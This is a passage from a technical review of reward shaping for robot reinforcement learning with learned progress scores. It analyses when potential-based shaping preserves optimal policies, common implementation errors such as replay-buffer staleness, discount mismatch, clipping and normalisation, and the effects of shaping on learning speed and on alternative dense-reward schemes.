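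Müller and Kudenko do not use the answers in this way. They fit a network that gives each image i a single score r(i), so that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

exp r(i) / (exp r(i) + exp r(j)).

When the two orders of a pair of images produce contradictory answers, the fit pulls the two images' scores together. The score is then mapped into the range from 0 to 1, multiplied by 0.9 and used as the potential, which is set to 0 at terminal states. Each image has one score whatever the network has learned, so the differences cancel around every loop. The fit may still lose information because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a set of preferences need not correspond to any single consistent score.

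The alternative is to keep a running total of the predicted changes and use that total as the potential. After one trip around the loop above, the peg is back on the table and the total is 0.1 higher. The same image now has two scores, so the total depends on history and the critic needs it as an input. But circling no longer increases the robot's return, because the shaping reward later subtracts whatever total has built up.

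Tan and colleagues accumulate changes so that the total stays between 0 and 1. Their model predicts a "hop", a share of the remaining distance if the robot moves forward or of the progress already made if it moves back. From 0.5, a hop of +0.4 leads to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The correct hop back would be about −0.29. If the model predicts −0.2, the robot returns to its old position with a score of 0.56 instead of 0.5. Repeating the movement brings the score towards a limit of about 0.62, so the errors stay bounded but the score still depends on the path.

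To limit this drift, Tan and colleagues average the running total with two estimates that do not depend on the path, one comparing the current images directly with the start and the other with the goal. An error in the previous score enters the new average with a weight of at most one third, so after four steps at most 1/81 of it remains. Their proof writes the score as a function of the current state, which is nearly accurate for the averaged score because past errors fade so quickly.

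The theorem's assumption that the potential depends only on the current state is much less accurate for an optional version of the scoring program designed for unfamiliar scenes. When its comparisons with the start and the goal disagree strongly, this version keeps the score close to its previous value. If a robot enters an unfamiliar position with a score of 0.3, the score stays near 0.3, and if it enters the same position with a score of 0.8, the score stays near 0.8. The shaping terms still telescope along each run, but a critic that receives only the image can't distinguish the two cases.

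Forbes and colleagues propose a fix that doesn't require a potential. The agent can receive any bonus that depends only on the past, and the program subtracts all the earlier bonuses on the last step of the episode. Each subtraction must be larger than the original bonus to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 given 50 steps before the end requires subtracting 0.1 / 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.165. When most bonuses are positive, the reward on the last step becomes very negative, and the agent may at first learn to avoid the states near the end of an episode, which in a robot task include the moment of success. Forbes and colleagues reduce this effect by subtracting the average bonus at each earlier step and accounting for those subtractions in the final correction.

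### Noisy and changing scores

A vision-language model may give the same image different scores if it is queried once when the robot arrives and again when it leaves. Random differences unrelated to the robot's actions average out and only make learning noisier, but a systematic difference is worse. Suppose the true score is 0.6, but the model returns 0.62 when the image is in the "after" position of the prompt and 0.58 when it is in the "before" position. A robot that waits then earns 0.99 × 0.62 − 0.58 ≈ 0.034 at every step, for a total of about 3.4. Querying the model once per frame and reusing the stored score for both arrival and departure fixes this.

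Even random potentials leave the best policy unchanged if the potential drawn when the agent enters a state is stored and reused when it leaves. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each time the agent entered a square, the program drew a random potential between 0 and 50, then subtracted the same number when the agent left. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agent learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than without shaping. The agent stored its values in a table, so the experiment doesn't cover the complications of neural networks and replay.

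The experiment illustrates a theorem about potentials that change while the agent learns. If Φₖ is the potential in force at step k, the shaping term must be

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The robot receives the score of its new state on arrival, and that same score is subtracted on the next step, even if the model has changed in the meantime. The sum then telescopes to −Φ₀(s₀) as before. Devlin and Kudenko's proof requires only that the scores be paired this way, along with the usual conditions on the size of the potential and on the end of an episode. They were arguing against a published view that an agent could not converge until its potential had settled.

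PROGRESSOR's model changes in this way because its push-back repeatedly lowers the scores of the robot's own frames by a tenth. Suppose a designer uses PROGRESSOR's score as a potential, and an update in the middle of an episode lowers the current frame's score from 0.9 to 0.81. If the program subtracts the new score when the robot moves on, the robot keeps 0.99 × 0.09, or about 0.089, in extra reward. Updating the model only between episodes avoids the problem, because the potential then stays fixed within each episode.

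### Old rewards in the replay buffer

A replay buffer brings the problem back, because it holds steps from many episodes and so from many versions of the model. Suppose that in one stored step the robot lifted the peg, and the old model scored the state before the lift at 0.5 and the state after it at 0.9. The new model scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. The program can compute the shaping reward for this step in three ways.

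| Scores used | Shaping reward |
|---|---|
| Old for both states | 0.391 |
| New for both states | 0.293 |
| New for arrival, old for departure | 0.193 |

The last row has the form of Devlin and Kudenko's formula and would be correct if the model had changed during that step. But in the buffer, the next stored step still subtracts the old score of 0.9 on departure. The robot gains 0.99 × 0.7 and then loses 0.99 × 0.9, a net loss of 0.198 for passing through a promising position. Bahrpeyma stresses that no version of the theorem covers this mismatch.

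Keeping the old scores for both states preserves an accurate record of each episode, and the sums within each episode still telescope. But a training batch draws single steps from different episodes. Suppose two actions lead from the same first state to the same second state, and the robot tried one before the update and the other after it. The actions are equally good, but if the critic has adapted to the new model, its target for the older action is higher by 0.391 − 0.293 = 0.098, only because that action was recorded before the update.

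Using the new scores for both states removes this difference. All the rewards in the buffer then come from one potential, so Ng and colleagues' theorem for fixed potentials applies until the next update. Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored rewards after each round of new labels and cite the theorem about changing potentials as their guarantee. Bahrpeyma objects that it is unclear from their description whether they recompute both scores, and that the theorem they cite would not apply either way.

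Their algorithm recomputes the "shaping rewards" with the updated model, which most naturally means that it recomputes both scores. If so, the objection applies only to the citation, and the method is sound at each moment. Neither theorem establishes whether the critic learns fast enough to track the updates. After every update, the correct shaped value of each state shifts by the size of the change in its score, and the critic has to learn the new values starting from its current estimates.

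Bahrpeyma lists other ways to limit the damage, such as emptying the buffer after each update or letting the model change only slowly, but found no controlled study comparing them. Algorithms that train only on fresh data avoid stale rewards, but their critics must still follow a changing target. When an algorithm computes a target from several consecutive steps, the scores for those steps must also be consistent with one another.

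### Discount factors and action chunks

Devlin and Kudenko state that the γ in the shaping term must equal the discount factor in the learner's updates. The two can differ when a designer changes one setting and forgets the other. If the shaping code uses β and the learner uses γ, the mismatch adds raw progress to the reward with a weight of β − γ. Rewarding the plain change in progress is the case β = 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) correctly does not claim policy invariance for the rewards it studies, which a language model wrote without the discount correction.

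If β is below γ, the extra term penalizes progress. Suppose the shaping code still uses 0.99 after the designer raises the learner's discount factor to 0.999. The robot needs 50 steps to bring the peg from the table to the hole, and its score rises evenly from 0 to 0.9 on the way. The mismatch reduces its return by about 0.20 over those steps. Leaving the peg on the table incurs no penalty, so the robot should attempt the task only if a push succeeds with a probability above about 0.21. Under the sparse reward, any chance of success would justify the attempt.

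The same mistake can arise when a policy outputs a chunk of commands, say ten at a time, and the learner treats the chunk as one decision. Tan and colleagues derive the discount factor as γ = e^(−λh), where λ is a fixed rate and h is the length of a time step, so longer steps need stronger discounting. For a chunk of ten steps with γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, and the correct shaping term is

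γ¹⁰Φ(sₜ₊₁₀) − Φ(sₜ).

The shaping term for a ten-step chunk, discounted by 0.99^10, equals the discounted sum of the ten separate shaping terms, so the program has to score only the first and last frames. If it mistakenly uses 0.99 instead of 0.99^10, a robot that keeps waiting above the hole at progress 0.9 gets a return of about −0.09 instead of the correct −0.9. A push still has a return of about q − 0.9, so waiting is better unless q exceeds about 0.81. If the robot interrupts a chunk after four steps, the exponent must be 4.

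### Clipping and normalisation

Designers sometimes clip negative changes in progress to zero so that the robot isn't penalized for stepping back to get a better grip. Suppose the robot moves from a score of 0.5 to 0.6 and back again. The unclipped changes are +0.1 and −0.1, which cancel. After clipping they are +0.1 and 0, so every loop earns 0.1. If the robot repeats this loop forever with γ = 0.99, its return is about 5, five times the reward for success. Clipping the proper shaping term gives nearly the same result, because the move forward earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094 and the move back earns 0.

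According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the next-step subtraction keeps shaping out of the total return. Clipping removes that subtraction, so it recreates the reward that led Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent to ride in circles. The robot may be able to collect this reward without moving. If the score of a motionless scene flickers by 0.01 from frame to frame, the plain changes in score, once clipped, add up to about 0.5 in discounted reward over an endless wait.

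Clipping large changes in both directions fails too. With a limit of 0.05, a robot can climb from 0.5 to 0.6 in two steps and earn the full 0.1, then drop back in one step and lose only 0.05. Designers can safely clip the score itself, before the program computes differences. To tolerate backward steps, they can use the highest score reached so far as the potential. This potential stays constant while the robot regrips, but the critic needs it as an input.

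Many training programs also normalise rewards to keep their size stable. Dividing the whole reward by a fixed positive number is harmless, since it rescales every return equally. Dividing only the shaping term by a fixed number is also harmless, since it amounts to choosing a smaller or larger Φ. Dividing by a running estimate of the spread can introduce an error, because the divisor may change between arrival and departure. If the divisor falls from 0.5 to 0.4 after the robot reaches a score of 0.9, the robot gains about 1.78 on arrival and loses about 2.23 on departure. The error shrinks as the divisor stabilises.

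Subtracting the average reward can do lasting harm in a task that ends. Suppose the robot has spent most of its time waiting above the hole, where proper shaping gives −0.009 per step, and the program subtracts that average from every reward. Waiting now earns 0 and a push returns q − 0.891, so pushing is better under these rewards only if q is above 0.891. Bahrpeyma treats normalisation as an implementation choice rather than a condition for invariance, which is fair for scaling by a fixed factor but too lenient for subtracting an average.

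The order of operations matters for the same reason. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) requires the critic to use the same shaped reward throughout training, and its code adds the shaping term before the training library reads the reward. This keeps the critic's targets consistent, but any clipping or normalisation the library later applies will also affect the shaping term.

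| Assumption | Typical violation | Consequence | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score depends only on the current state | The model reads earlier frames | The ranking of policies survives, but an image-only critic gets conflicting targets | Give the critic the same frames or, where the image shows the full task state, the score |
| The score does not depend on coming actions | The model or a smoothing filter uses later frames | Shaping favours some actions over others | Use past and current frames only |
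| Differences cancel around a loop | A pairwise model predicts changes separately | Circling can earn reward | Fit one score per image, or accumulate the changes into a potential |
| Arrival and departure use the same score | The program queries a noisy model twice | Learning gets noisier, or waiting earns a steady bonus | Store one score per frame |
| The potential stays fixed during an episode | The model changes between arrival and departure | The robot keeps or loses the difference | Subtract the stored arrival score, or update between episodes |
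| Training rewards come from one potential | The replay buffer mixes model versions | Equally good actions get different targets | Recompute both scores with the current model |
| Shaping and learner use the same discount | Settings differ, or the policy acts in chunks | Raw progress enters as a bonus or penalty | Use the learner's γ, raised to the number of steps in the chunk |
| The learner receives the full shaping term | The program clips negative changes | Moving back and forth earns 0.1 per loop in the example | Clip the score before taking differences |
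| Rewards keep a fixed scale and zero point | The program uses a running spread or subtracts an average | Payments no longer cancel, or waiting becomes too attractive | Use a fixed scale and subtract no average |

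## What theory says about learning speed

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a robot may still take longer to find that policy, or run out of training time first. The theorem of Ng and colleagues is about how policies compare with one another, so it guarantees nothing about the algorithm that searches among them.

Even a perfect potential, V*(s), the expected return from state s under an optimal policy, doesn't guarantee fast learning. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other, so the agent can distinguish them after a single step. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Müller and Kudenko, describes an agent that used this potential to cross a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0. When they started at 1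 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 made every action the agent tried look worse than the untried ones, so it had to keep trying everything. Starting at −1 made the first action it tried look better than the rest, so it repeated that action.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Starting values matter this much because shaping is, in the simplest case, a way of setting them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry by a fraction α of the error

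r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a),

where the maximum runs over the actions available in the next state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proves that the same experience changes both tables by the same amounts.

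Suppose the potential is 0.4 when the peg is near the block and 0.9 when it is above the hole. Let γ = 0.99 and α = 0.5, and let the shaped learner's table start at 0 and the unshaped learner's at the potentials. The robot moves the peg from near the block to above the hole, pushes it in for a reward of 1, and makes the first move again in the next episode. The first time it makes that move, the shaped learner's error is its shaping reward, 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.491. The unshaped learner gets no reward for the move, but its error is also 0.491 because it discounts the 0.9 in its table and subtracts the 0.4.

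| Step | Error for both learners | New entry with shaping | New entry with raised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move above the hole | 0.491 | 0.2455 | 0.6455 |
| Push succeeds | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Move above the hole again | 0.295 | 0.393 | 0.793 |

The two tables always differ by 0.4 for every action in the first state and by 0.9 for every action in the second. Most learners choose actions by the differences between entries in the same state, so both robots behave alike. This holds for ε-greedy learners, which take the action with the highest entry except for a small share ε of random choices.

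Two tabular learners that meet the conditions for this equivalence choose each action with the same probability, so they are equally likely to meet any given sequence of experience. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions "unrealistically strict" because both learners must see the same samples, but that objection is too strong here.

Neural networks are a more serious limit. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, states the equivalence only for tables, where changing one entry leaves the others alone. Training a network on one image changes its outputs for many others. If a designer trains a critic to reproduce Φ and then discards the progress model, later updates can therefore erase the learned values for situations the robot hasn't reached yet. The equivalence still holds if the program keeps Φ(s) outside the network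 and adds it to the network's output, because the errors are then the same as under shaping. It fails if the potential changes during training, since a learner has only one set of starting values.

### Full returns reduce shaping to a baseline

Some algorithms wait until the episode ends and use the actual return instead of a critic's prediction. The simplest is REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. With the final potential at 0, shaping subtracts Φ(sₜ) from the return from step t onwards, whichever action the robot takes there, so Φ(sₜ) is what researchers call a *baseline*. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows this for discounted returns, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) gives a short derivation without discounting.

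A baseline has no effect on the average update. Suppose the robot has one step left and pushes with probability 0.25, and one number in the policy controls that probability. REINFORCE multiplies the return by 0.75 after a push and by −0.25 after a wait, then moves the number in proportion to the result. If shaping adds a constant c to both returns, the average change is

0.25 × 0.75c − 0.75 × 0.25c = 0.

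The constant does affect the noise in the updates. If a push succeeds with probability 0.4, the average update is 0.075 with or without shaping. The variance is about 0.051 without shaping. A potential of 0.9 raises it to 0.101, while a potential of 0.1, the true expected return under this policy, lowers it to 0.041. So shaping can help REINFORCE a little, but only as far as Φ resembles the current policy's expected return. A policy that rarely succeeds has a low expected return even when the peg is close to the hole.

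Even this effect disappears when an algorithm compares several attempts from the same start. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from language-model training, subtracts the group's average return from each attempt's return. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives it as REINFORCE with a particular baseline, where every action in an attempt gets the same credit. Suppose four attempts start at potential 0.3 and only the third succeeds. Without discounting, the sparse returns are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and the shaped returns are −0.3, −0.3, 0.7 and −0.3. Subtracting the average gives −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 and −0.25 in both cases. If all four attempts fail, the result is 0 for every attempt with either reward, so the robot learns nothing from how close each attempt came.

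A designer could restore a signal by keeping the final potentials, but this is riskier than it looks because GRPO usually also divides by the spread of returns in the group. Suppose four failed attempts end at progress 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the designer gives progress a weight of only 0.01. After the division, the last attempt's score is about 1.34, the same as with a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in language-model agents. The shaping reward could change an episode's return by no more than its small weight, yet it dominated the updates in groups where every attempt failed. The paper attributes the collapse of its agents' training mainly to this effect.

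Exploration theory contains a similar null result. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) bounds learning time using the returns of policies, and shaping does not change the differences between those returns. The paper concludes that shaping should not affect the efficiency of ε-greedy exploration, and remarks that this may seem surprising given shaping's practical success. A possible explanation, based on Wiewiora's result, is that the benefit comes from the starting values, which a comparison of policies' returns leaves out.

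### How a critic lets shaping act early

Shaping has more influence when the learner doesn't wait for the full return. Schulman and colleagues study *generalised advantage estimation*, which many robot-learning programs use to judge actions. The method starts from the critic's one-step error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the shaped reward with the critic's own value V as the potential. It then adds up the later errors with a steeper discount than γ:

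Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the sum telescopes to the full return minus a baseline. At lower values, later errors count for less, and the estimate depends more on the critic. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the sum effectively covers about 17 steps, compared with about 100 at λ = 1.

Schulman and colleagues justify this by considering how an action changes the expected reward at each later step. Under a sparse reward, the effect of a good grasp may appear only 50 steps later. If the potential equals the policy's true value function, the whole effect appears in the shaped reward for the grasp, and later steps add only noise. A good approximation should move much of the effect to earlier steps. In their simulated tasks, intermediate values of λ usually worked best. For a two-legged walker, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99, and using only the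 one-step error worked poorly because the critic was inaccurate.

The same calculation shows what an outside progress estimate contributes. Early in training, the critic outputs values near 0, so the shaping rewards supply most of the signal. Their weighted sum is

−Φ(sₜ) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(sₜ₊₁) + γλΦ(sₜ₊₂) + …].

The first part is the harmless baseline. The second part favours actions that soon lead to high progress, and it vanishes at λ = 1. This bias guides the robot before its first success, but it can also draw the robot towards a false high score until the critic has learned to offset it.

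### Results that promise faster learning

Laud and DeJong use the reward horizon to bound learning time. A task has horizon H if looking H steps ahead is enough to find the best first action from any state on the optimal path, and noise doesn't hide the difference between good and bad choices. Their algorithm tries every short plan from a state until it knows the best action there, then moves on to the next state. The time it needs grows exponentially with H but doesn't depend on the total number of states. With four actions and no randomness, there are 64 three-step plans and about a million ten-step plans.

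Laud and DeJong also tested the idea on a simulated walking machine with ordinary Q-learning. The program gave a shaping reward after every action, or held the rewards back and gave their average every 5 or 15 actions. To walk 11 metres on average, the learner needed 1,400 episodes with immediate feedback, 2,700 with the 5-action delay, 4,500 with the 15-action delay, and 7,000 without shaping. They chose the most successful shaping function from their earlier work, so the experiment shows that prompt feedback helps when the feedback is already good. It doesn't test whether a potential built from a rough estimate would shorten the horizon in the same way.

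Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that potential-based shaping by itself wastes much of a good estimate. The learner still uses the original discount factor, so it still tries to work out consequences far in the future. Their method, HuRL, lowers the discount factor to λγ and replaces the missing future with a guess h of the optimal value:

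reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′).

Training starts with a lower λ and raises it towards 1, which restores the original task. Until then, the best policy for the modified task can be wrong for the original one. Suppose h is 0.9 above the hole, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.95. Waiting forever yields a return of about 0.75 and pushing yields q, the probability that the push succeeds, so the best policy for the modified task pushes only if q exceeds about 0.75. This threshold falls to about 0.45 at λ = 0.99 and 0.08 at λ = 0.999.

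Cheng and colleagues split the final policy's shortfall into *regret*, from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and *bias*, from solving the shortened task at all. The bias is 0 if h equals V*. If h is off by at most ε, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)².

With the numbers above, the multiplier is about 35, so an error of 0.03 in h allows a bias greater than 1. The robot can earn at most 1 in the peg task, so the bound is useful only if the estimate is very accurate.

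In the HuRL paper's simulated robot tasks, HuRL generally learned faster than the standard algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), while adding potential-based shaping to SAC made it worse. The paper attributes the worse result to shaping changing the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and not shortening the horizon. The paper describes tuning HuRL's schedule for each task but not the size of the potential, so the comparison probably understates what shaping can do.

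*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) proves that shaping can also speed up learning by reducing the number of states to explore. Its tabular algorithm gives bonuses to actions it has seldom tried. The algorithm scales those bonuses using Ṽ, an estimate of the optimal value, and caps its value predictions at βṼ, where β is at least 1. If a branch's cap is below the value of the best alternative, the algorithm soon stops exploring the states beyond that branch. The main term in the bound on total lost reward then depends on the number of remaining states, which may be far smaller than the total.

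In a maze where the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, the estimate let it ignore the side without the goal and learn much faster. The gain was smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. These results are for caps and bonuses, and Gupta and colleagues never add a potential difference to the reward.

The two theories also tolerate opposite errors. HuRL works best with cautious estimates, because it uses the estimate in place of future reward, and a falsely high value attracts the robot. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues requires V* ≤ βṼ everywhere, meaning that the true value never exceeds β times the estimate, because a falsely low value can permanently rule out the right route. If a progress model gives 0.1 to a robot that has backed away for a better grip, and β is 1.5, the algorithm caps the value at 0.15 even if the true value is 0.8. Video models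 make errors in both directions, so neither guarantee applies to them without further checks.

### How a wrong potential uses up the training time

Neither kind of error matters in the long run under potential-based shaping, but the learner has to correct both through experience. Suppose the peg is above the hole at potential 0.9, and a push succeeds with probability 0.4. The correct shaped values are −0.5 for pushing and −0.9 for waiting indefinitely. A critic that starts at 0 learns the value of pushing after relatively few attempts, because each push ends the episode. Its estimate for waiting falls slowly, because each step of waiting gives a reward of only −0.009. With a tabular critic and a learning rate of α = 0.1, the robot waits for about 810 steps, apart from random exploration, before pushing looks better again. At ten commands a second, that takes about 81 seconds for one position.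 A hundred such positions would take more than two hours if each had to be corrected separately.

Low scores on a necessary detour can cause longer delays. Suppose the robot must back away for five steps to improve its grip, and the potential falls at each step. An ε-greedy learner with four actions and ε = 0.1 picks any particular action that looks inferior with probability 0.025, so the chance of five such choices in a row is about one in 100 million. Wiewiora warns more generally that if the starting values are too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas high starting values keep it polynomial when actions have predictable results.

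When the number of attempts is limited, such delays become failures. If a robot succeeds by chance once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts. If a misleading potential cuts the rate to once in 10,000, that chance drops to about 26 per cent. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but a robot that never succeeds has no successful attempts from which to learn it. In Müller and Kudenko's simulated manipulation tasks, many runs with the sparse reward never reached the goal and received no reward throughout training.

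### The offset and scale of the potential

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes all returns equally, so it should make no difference in the ideal theory, but it does change the reward for each ordinary step. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.5 lowers each of these rewards by 0.005, and subtracting 0.5 raises them by as much. If a critic's value estimates start near 0, its estimates for familiar actions will therefore become lower or higher than those for untried ones, which changes what the robot explores.

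Discounting already has this effect on an ordinary progress estimate. In a 200-step task with steady progress, the estimate rises by 0.005 per step. Once it passes about 0.5, every forward step earns a slightly negative shaping reward, because 0.99Φ(s′) is less than Φ(s). Waiting earns even less, so forward steps still correctly rank above waiting, but after the robot first tries a forward step, that step looks worse than an action it has never tried. Shifting the potential below 0 removes this penalty, but then waiting and small backward steps earn positive rewards.

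Müller and Kudenko's 2025 paper tests different offsets, first in a grid world with a reward only at the goal. The agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the offset matched its starting values, even though the potential was a perfect guide. The paper then tests offsets with a deep Q-network, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network. When the task was to balance a pole on a cart, offsets that raised the reward per step left performance close to zero, while a zero offset or one that lowered the reward worked better than no shaping. When the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill with a penalty of 1 per step, only two of the offsets tested worked reliably, zero and one that cancelled the penalty, and the latter worked best.

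The size of these offsets probably explains part of the contrast. Raising every ordinary reward by 1 at γ = 0.99 requires subtracting 100 from the potential of every non-terminal state, while terminal states must stay at 0. The last step of an episode therefore earns about 100 extra. In the car task, the episode ends at the goal, so the extra reward encourages the car to reach it. In the pole task, the extra reward comes early if the pole falls, and a new critic has not yet learned that staying upright is worth just as much.

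The scale of the potential matters for a similar reason. When a push succeeds, the shaped reward is 1 − Φ(s). If a designer multiplies the progress estimate by 5, a robot at progress 0.9 has a potential of 4.5 and receives −3.5 for completing the task. Failing would give −4.5, so success is still better by 1. But if the critic's estimates start near 0, the −3.5 lowers its estimate for the successful action, and the robot may avoid that action for a long time. Keeping the potential below the goal reward of 1 makes the final reward positive, which is why Müller and Kudenko cap their potential at 0.9.

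The cap doesn't remove the delay for an uncertain push, because failing from a potential of 0.9 still brings a penalty of 0.9. Halving the potential to 0.45 would cut the 810 steps of waiting in the earlier example to about 120, but it would also halve the reward for every step that brings the peg closer.

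## Auxiliary rewards outside the potential-based form

Potential-based shaping with a progress model does not change which policy is best. Designers who trust their progress model often want stronger guidance, so they give the robot a dense reward that does not cancel out over the episode.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* that policy invariance is the wrong goal in practice. Designers add a dense reward to get a better policy from a limited amount of training, and invariance doesn't guarantee one. When success is rare, a policy trained only on the dense reward often completes the task more reliably than one trained only on success. Lee and colleagues report that methods with an invariance guarantee often do worse than simply training on the dense reward. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't guarantee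 anything about learning speed. But dropping the guarantee exposes the robot to errors in the dense reward, and the alternatives differ in how much damage those errors can do.

### Weights that stay and weights that fade

The simplest alternative adds the estimate to the sparse reward with a constant weight. This takes one line of code, and the guidance stays as strong late in training as it was at the start. However, it can change which policy is optimal. In the peg example, any weight above about 0.011 makes waiting better than an insertion that is certain to succeed.

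*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested such a sum early on with a vision-language model. The model turns the camera image and a written instruction into vectors, and the dense reward is their cosine similarity, which is high when the vectors point in similar directions. Fu and colleagues weighted this reward by 0.05 and trained a standard algorithm on ten simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. The average success rate was 37 per cent with the sparse reward alone and 28 per cent with the sum.

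On the door-opening task, the sum reduced success from 50 per cent to zero. The arm moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. It then stayed in a corner and never produced a success to learn from. A small weight doesn't prevent this, because the reward accumulates. With γ = 0.99 and a weight of 0.05, holding a similarity of 0.2 forever is worth as much as completing the task once.

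FuRL adds two remedies. The first trains two small networks on top of the frozen model so that images from successful attempts score above images from failed ones, and later images in a success score above earlier ones. Until the first success, FuRL ranks images by their distance from a picture of the goal. The second remedy alternates control within each episode between the main agent and another agent trained only on the sparse reward, which can move the arm out of positions where the main agent gets stuck. Alternation alone raised the average to 54 per cent, and both remedies together raised it to 76 per cent. No version solved peg insertion or pick-and-place.

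Fu and colleagues also found that large weights usually worked poorly and small ones could make learning slow or erratic. Müller and Kudenko later found that their potential-based reward outperformed adding a learned preference reward directly, so there is still reason for caution about plain addition.

A designer can also start with a large weight and reduce it to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which lowers the weight by a fixed amount after each episode. Once the weight is zero, the robot trains on the original task, so the original optimal policies are optimal again. Whether the robot finds one of them depends on what it has learned by then and how much training remains.

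Suppose a push succeeds with probability 0.4, and the weight on raw progress falls evenly from 0.1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes. Waiting above the hole is the better policy for any constant weight above about 0.0045, so until about episode 955 the current reward favours never pushing. If the robot then pushes in only one attempt in 200 through exploration, it needs 500 further attempts on average for its first success. A replay buffer can prolong the problem if it stores combined rewards calculated with old weights, so the program should store the success and progress rewards separately and combine them using the current weight.

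The schedule can also end too early. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, studied curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Across 61 Atari games, a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule worked better than a constant one. But when an algorithm adjusted the bonus's weight during training, it raised the weight late in training in some games, and in one of these the score jumped at the same time.

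### Scoring every failure below every success

Another approach scores whole attempts, giving each success the maximum score and each failure a lower score based on its progress. A failed attempt can't outscore a success, however convincing it looks. The learner can also tell a near miss from an attempt that achieved nothing, which it couldn't do from a success signal alone.

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to train vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot commands. A pretrained video model converts each attempt into a vector, and SRPO clusters the vectors of successful attempts. A success scores 1, and a failure scores between 0 and 1 depending on how close its vector is to the nearest cluster centre, compared with the other failures. The policy update uses each attempt's score relative to its group, as in GRPO.

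Ranking attempts correctly does not guarantee a correct ranking of policies. If a policy succeeds with probability p and its failures score f on average, its expected score is

p + (1 − p)f.

If a success scores 1, a policy that succeeds 50 per cent of the time and scores 0 on its failures averages 0.50. A policy that succeeds 40 per cent of the time and scores 0.5 on its failures averages 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70. The second policy ranks higher even though it fails more often and every success outscores every failure.

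The rule does preserve the best policies if some policy always succeeds, because that policy scores 1 and any policy that sometimes fails scores less. Without such a policy, the peg problem returns. Suppose a push succeeds 40 per cent of the time and otherwise drops the peg, which scores 0. Pushing then scores 0.4 on average, while holding the peg above the hole until time runs out scores 0.9, so the robot maximizes its score by holding the peg.

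Multiplying the failure scores by 0.1 would correct the first comparison, since the second policy would then get 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43. But GRPO usually divides by the spread of scores in a group, which cancels the factor of 0.1 when every attempt in the group fails.

SRPO's failure scores also depend on the batch. SRPO takes each failure's distance, subtracts the average for all failures in the batch, divides by the spread and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If that conversion is centred on 0.5, an average failure scores 0.5 whether most failures nearly finished the task or barely started it. The score therefore can't be used as a percentage of completion.

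On LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, Fei and colleagues started with a model that had seen one demonstration per task, and training with SRPO raised its success rate from 48.9 to 99.2 per cent. On the hardest group of tasks, which require long sequences of actions, the rate rose from 17.3 to 98.6 per cent in 219 training steps. Methods that used GRPO and rewarded only success had already reached 96.9 to 98.0 per cent, so SRPO's clearer advantage is that it learned faster than GRPO in direct comparisons.

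Policies can succeed almost every time on these tasks, so the experiment is close to the case in which the rule is safe. The quality of the progress score still mattered. When Fei and colleagues replaced their video model with a general-purpose image model, learning started quickly but stalled at about 85 per cent.

They also used the progress scores to train two models for a real robot arm on five tasks, including folding towels and cleaning a whiteboard. Average success was 66.8 and 86.7 per cent higher than with ordinary imitation training. The training with progress scores used recorded attempts, so the models could not search for new behaviour that would exploit the scores.

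### Rewarding only confident progress

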